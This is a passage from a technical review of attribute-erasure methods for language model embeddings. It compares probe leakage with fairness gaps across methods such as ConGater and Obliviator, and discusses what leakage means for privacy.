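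They also calculated the correlation between low leakage and small gaps. They fitted a normal distribution to each method's five runs, drew 20,000 random points for each of five groups of similar methods, and found correlations of 0.072 on DIAL and −0.222 on BIOS. The simulated points add no evidence beyond the 40 training runs on each dataset, and the result depends on which methods they included, one of which leaks the attribute by design. The study shows that leakage is a poor guide when comparing different kinds of method, but it provides little evidence about complete removal, because no method brought the gender probe near chance on BIOS.

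The choice of training settings can affect fairness more than leakage does. *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2021) tested diverse adversaries on the same DIAL data and reported a gap of 30.6 points, compared with 9.6 in 2022. Leakage was probably similar, since a linear probe scored 82.0% in the earlier study and a nonlinear one scored 78.8% in the later study. In 2021, Shen, Han and colleagues chose the settings with the smallest gap among those close to the best accuracy, while in 2022 they weighed accuracy and the gap together.

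ConGater allows a cleaner comparison because only the strength of removal, ω, changes within each trained model. Masoudian and colleagues measured the gap on BERT-Base while raising ω from 0 to 1. Leakage fell substantially, but the average gap on BIOS and FDCL18 fell only slightly. They interpret this as consistent with Shen and colleagues' result.

In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) similarly show that a model's associations between protected groups and loaded words, such as slurs or prestigious job titles, can be independent of how fairly the model performs.

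### Stronger erasure and smaller gaps

Akbari and colleagues found that erasing dialect with Obliviator did make sentiment predictions fairer. The table gives their results for DeepMoji embeddings of DIAL tweets, without sentiment labels. Each cell shows the difference in positive predictions between the dialect groups, then the root-mean-square gap, both in points. (The paper's printed formula for the gap omits the subtraction between groups, but the reported values are too small to have come from it.)

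| Dialect probe | Balanced sample | 80/20 sample |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 10.8 / 13.6 | 37.5 / 38.2 |
| 75% | 6.7 / 10.3 | 22.9 / 23.5 |
| 65% | 2.8 / 9.2 | 2.0 / 9.2 |
| 55% | 2.4 / 9.1 | 6.7 / 9.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement came before the probe's accuracy fell below 65%. In the 80/20 sample, lowering the probe's accuracy from 65% to 55% left the root-mean-square gap unchanged and increased the difference in positive predictions, while sentiment accuracy fell another six points. A small gap is also weaker evidence of fairness when sentiment accuracy is this low (57.8%), because a classifier that guesses at random treats both groups equally.

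The formula for balanced data suggests why the gap stopped falling at about 9 points. If the test tweets in the balanced sample were also balanced, the classifier's accuracy differed between the dialect groups by √(13.6² − 10.8²) = 8.3 points before erasure and by 8.8 points afterwards. Erasure made the classifier's rates of positive predictions more equal but did not help with the dialect that it classified less accurately. This may also be why none of the methods in Shen and colleagues' comparison brought the gap below 9.4 points on the same kind of embedding.

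On BERT embeddings for the mention task, Obliviator reduced the difference in positive predictions from 21.9 points to 0.6 and the root-mean-square gap from 21.1 to 4.2. On BIOS, it reduced the root-mean-square gap from 15.7 points to 4.6, but the average difference in how often women and men receive each predicted occupation fell only from 2.0 points to 1.5. If that average weights all 28 occupations equally, a classifier given only the predicted occupation could still identify gender with a balanced accuracy of about 60%. This is hard to reconcile with the near-chance probe scores that Akbari and colleagues report for complete erasure. The fairness figures may come from an earlier stage of erasure, or the average may give common occupations more weight.

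Simai and colleagues compared their autoencoder with Obliviator on BERT embeddings for DIAL sentiment. When positive predictions differed by about 3 points between groups, the autoencoder had about 69% sentiment accuracy, while Obliviator had about 60% without sentiment labels and 67% with them. At a root-mean-square gap of about 4 points, the autoencoder had about 70% accuracy. Obliviator barely reached 60% without labels and never got the gap that low with them. These comparisons hold fairness roughly constant, so they show that the autoencoder did not become fairer merely by predicting sentiment badly. Simai and colleagues still warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness and that incomplete erasure can give a false sense of protection.

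### Why the results differ

Part of the difference probably comes from how much each classifier relied on the attribute before removal. In the 80/20 sentiment data, dialect was a useful shortcut during training, and the gap without removal was almost 40 points. Masoudian and colleagues balanced BIOS and FDCL18 before training by repeating examples until each task class had equal numbers from both groups. This removed most of the benefit of such a shortcut, so ConGater had less unfairness to remove.

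A classifier may also make no use of the leaked information. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding stores occupation, another stores gender, and the classifier uses only the first. In balanced data, deleting the gender coordinate lowers a gender probe's accuracy from 100% to chance without changing any of the classifier's predictions. Resampling can stop a classifier from using dialect even though the embedding still contains it.

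Incomplete removal is another possible explanation. At full strength, ConGater still let probes predict gender on BIOS with a balanced accuracy of 58.7% and dialect on FDCL18 with 67.5%. By the relation given earlier, a yes-or-no classifier's rate of positive predictions could then differ by 17 points between women and men, or by 35 points between dialect groups. A method can therefore remove much of the information a probe uses while leaving most of what the classifier uses. In Akbari and colleagues' 80/20 sample, by contrast, a probe accuracy of 65% would have allowed a difference of 30 points in positive predictions, but the difference was only 2 points.

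An organisation that wants fair decisions should therefore measure the gaps between groups in those decisions. Leakage scores cannot replace that measurement. If resampling closes the gaps, removing the attribute may be unnecessary.

### Removal for privacy

Leakage harms privacy even if no classifier ever makes a decision about the person. Shen and colleagues' method of giving the classifier the attribute had one of the smallest gaps on BIOS and the highest accuracy, but anyone with access to its internal vectors could identify gender every time.

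Changing a model's behaviour can even make the attribute easier to recover. Simai and colleagues tried to switch the gender in Llama-2-7B's internal vectors for biographies, then counted how often the model preferred words of the new gender as its next word. Adding a fixed direction to the vectors succeeded in 92.6% of cases, but new probes recovered the original gender with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for unchanged vectors. The shift depends on the original gender, so it probably leaves a trace of its own. Their autoencoder succeeded in 99.2% of cases and lowered the probes' accuracy to 63.3%, but accuracy at predicting the person's profession also fell, from 56.2% to 49.5%.

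Guarding also has an advantage over resampling when an organisation shares its embeddings. It ensures demographic parity for every classifier that a recipient trains on those embeddings alone, at least in the population where the guarantee holds, while resampling makes only one classifier fairer.
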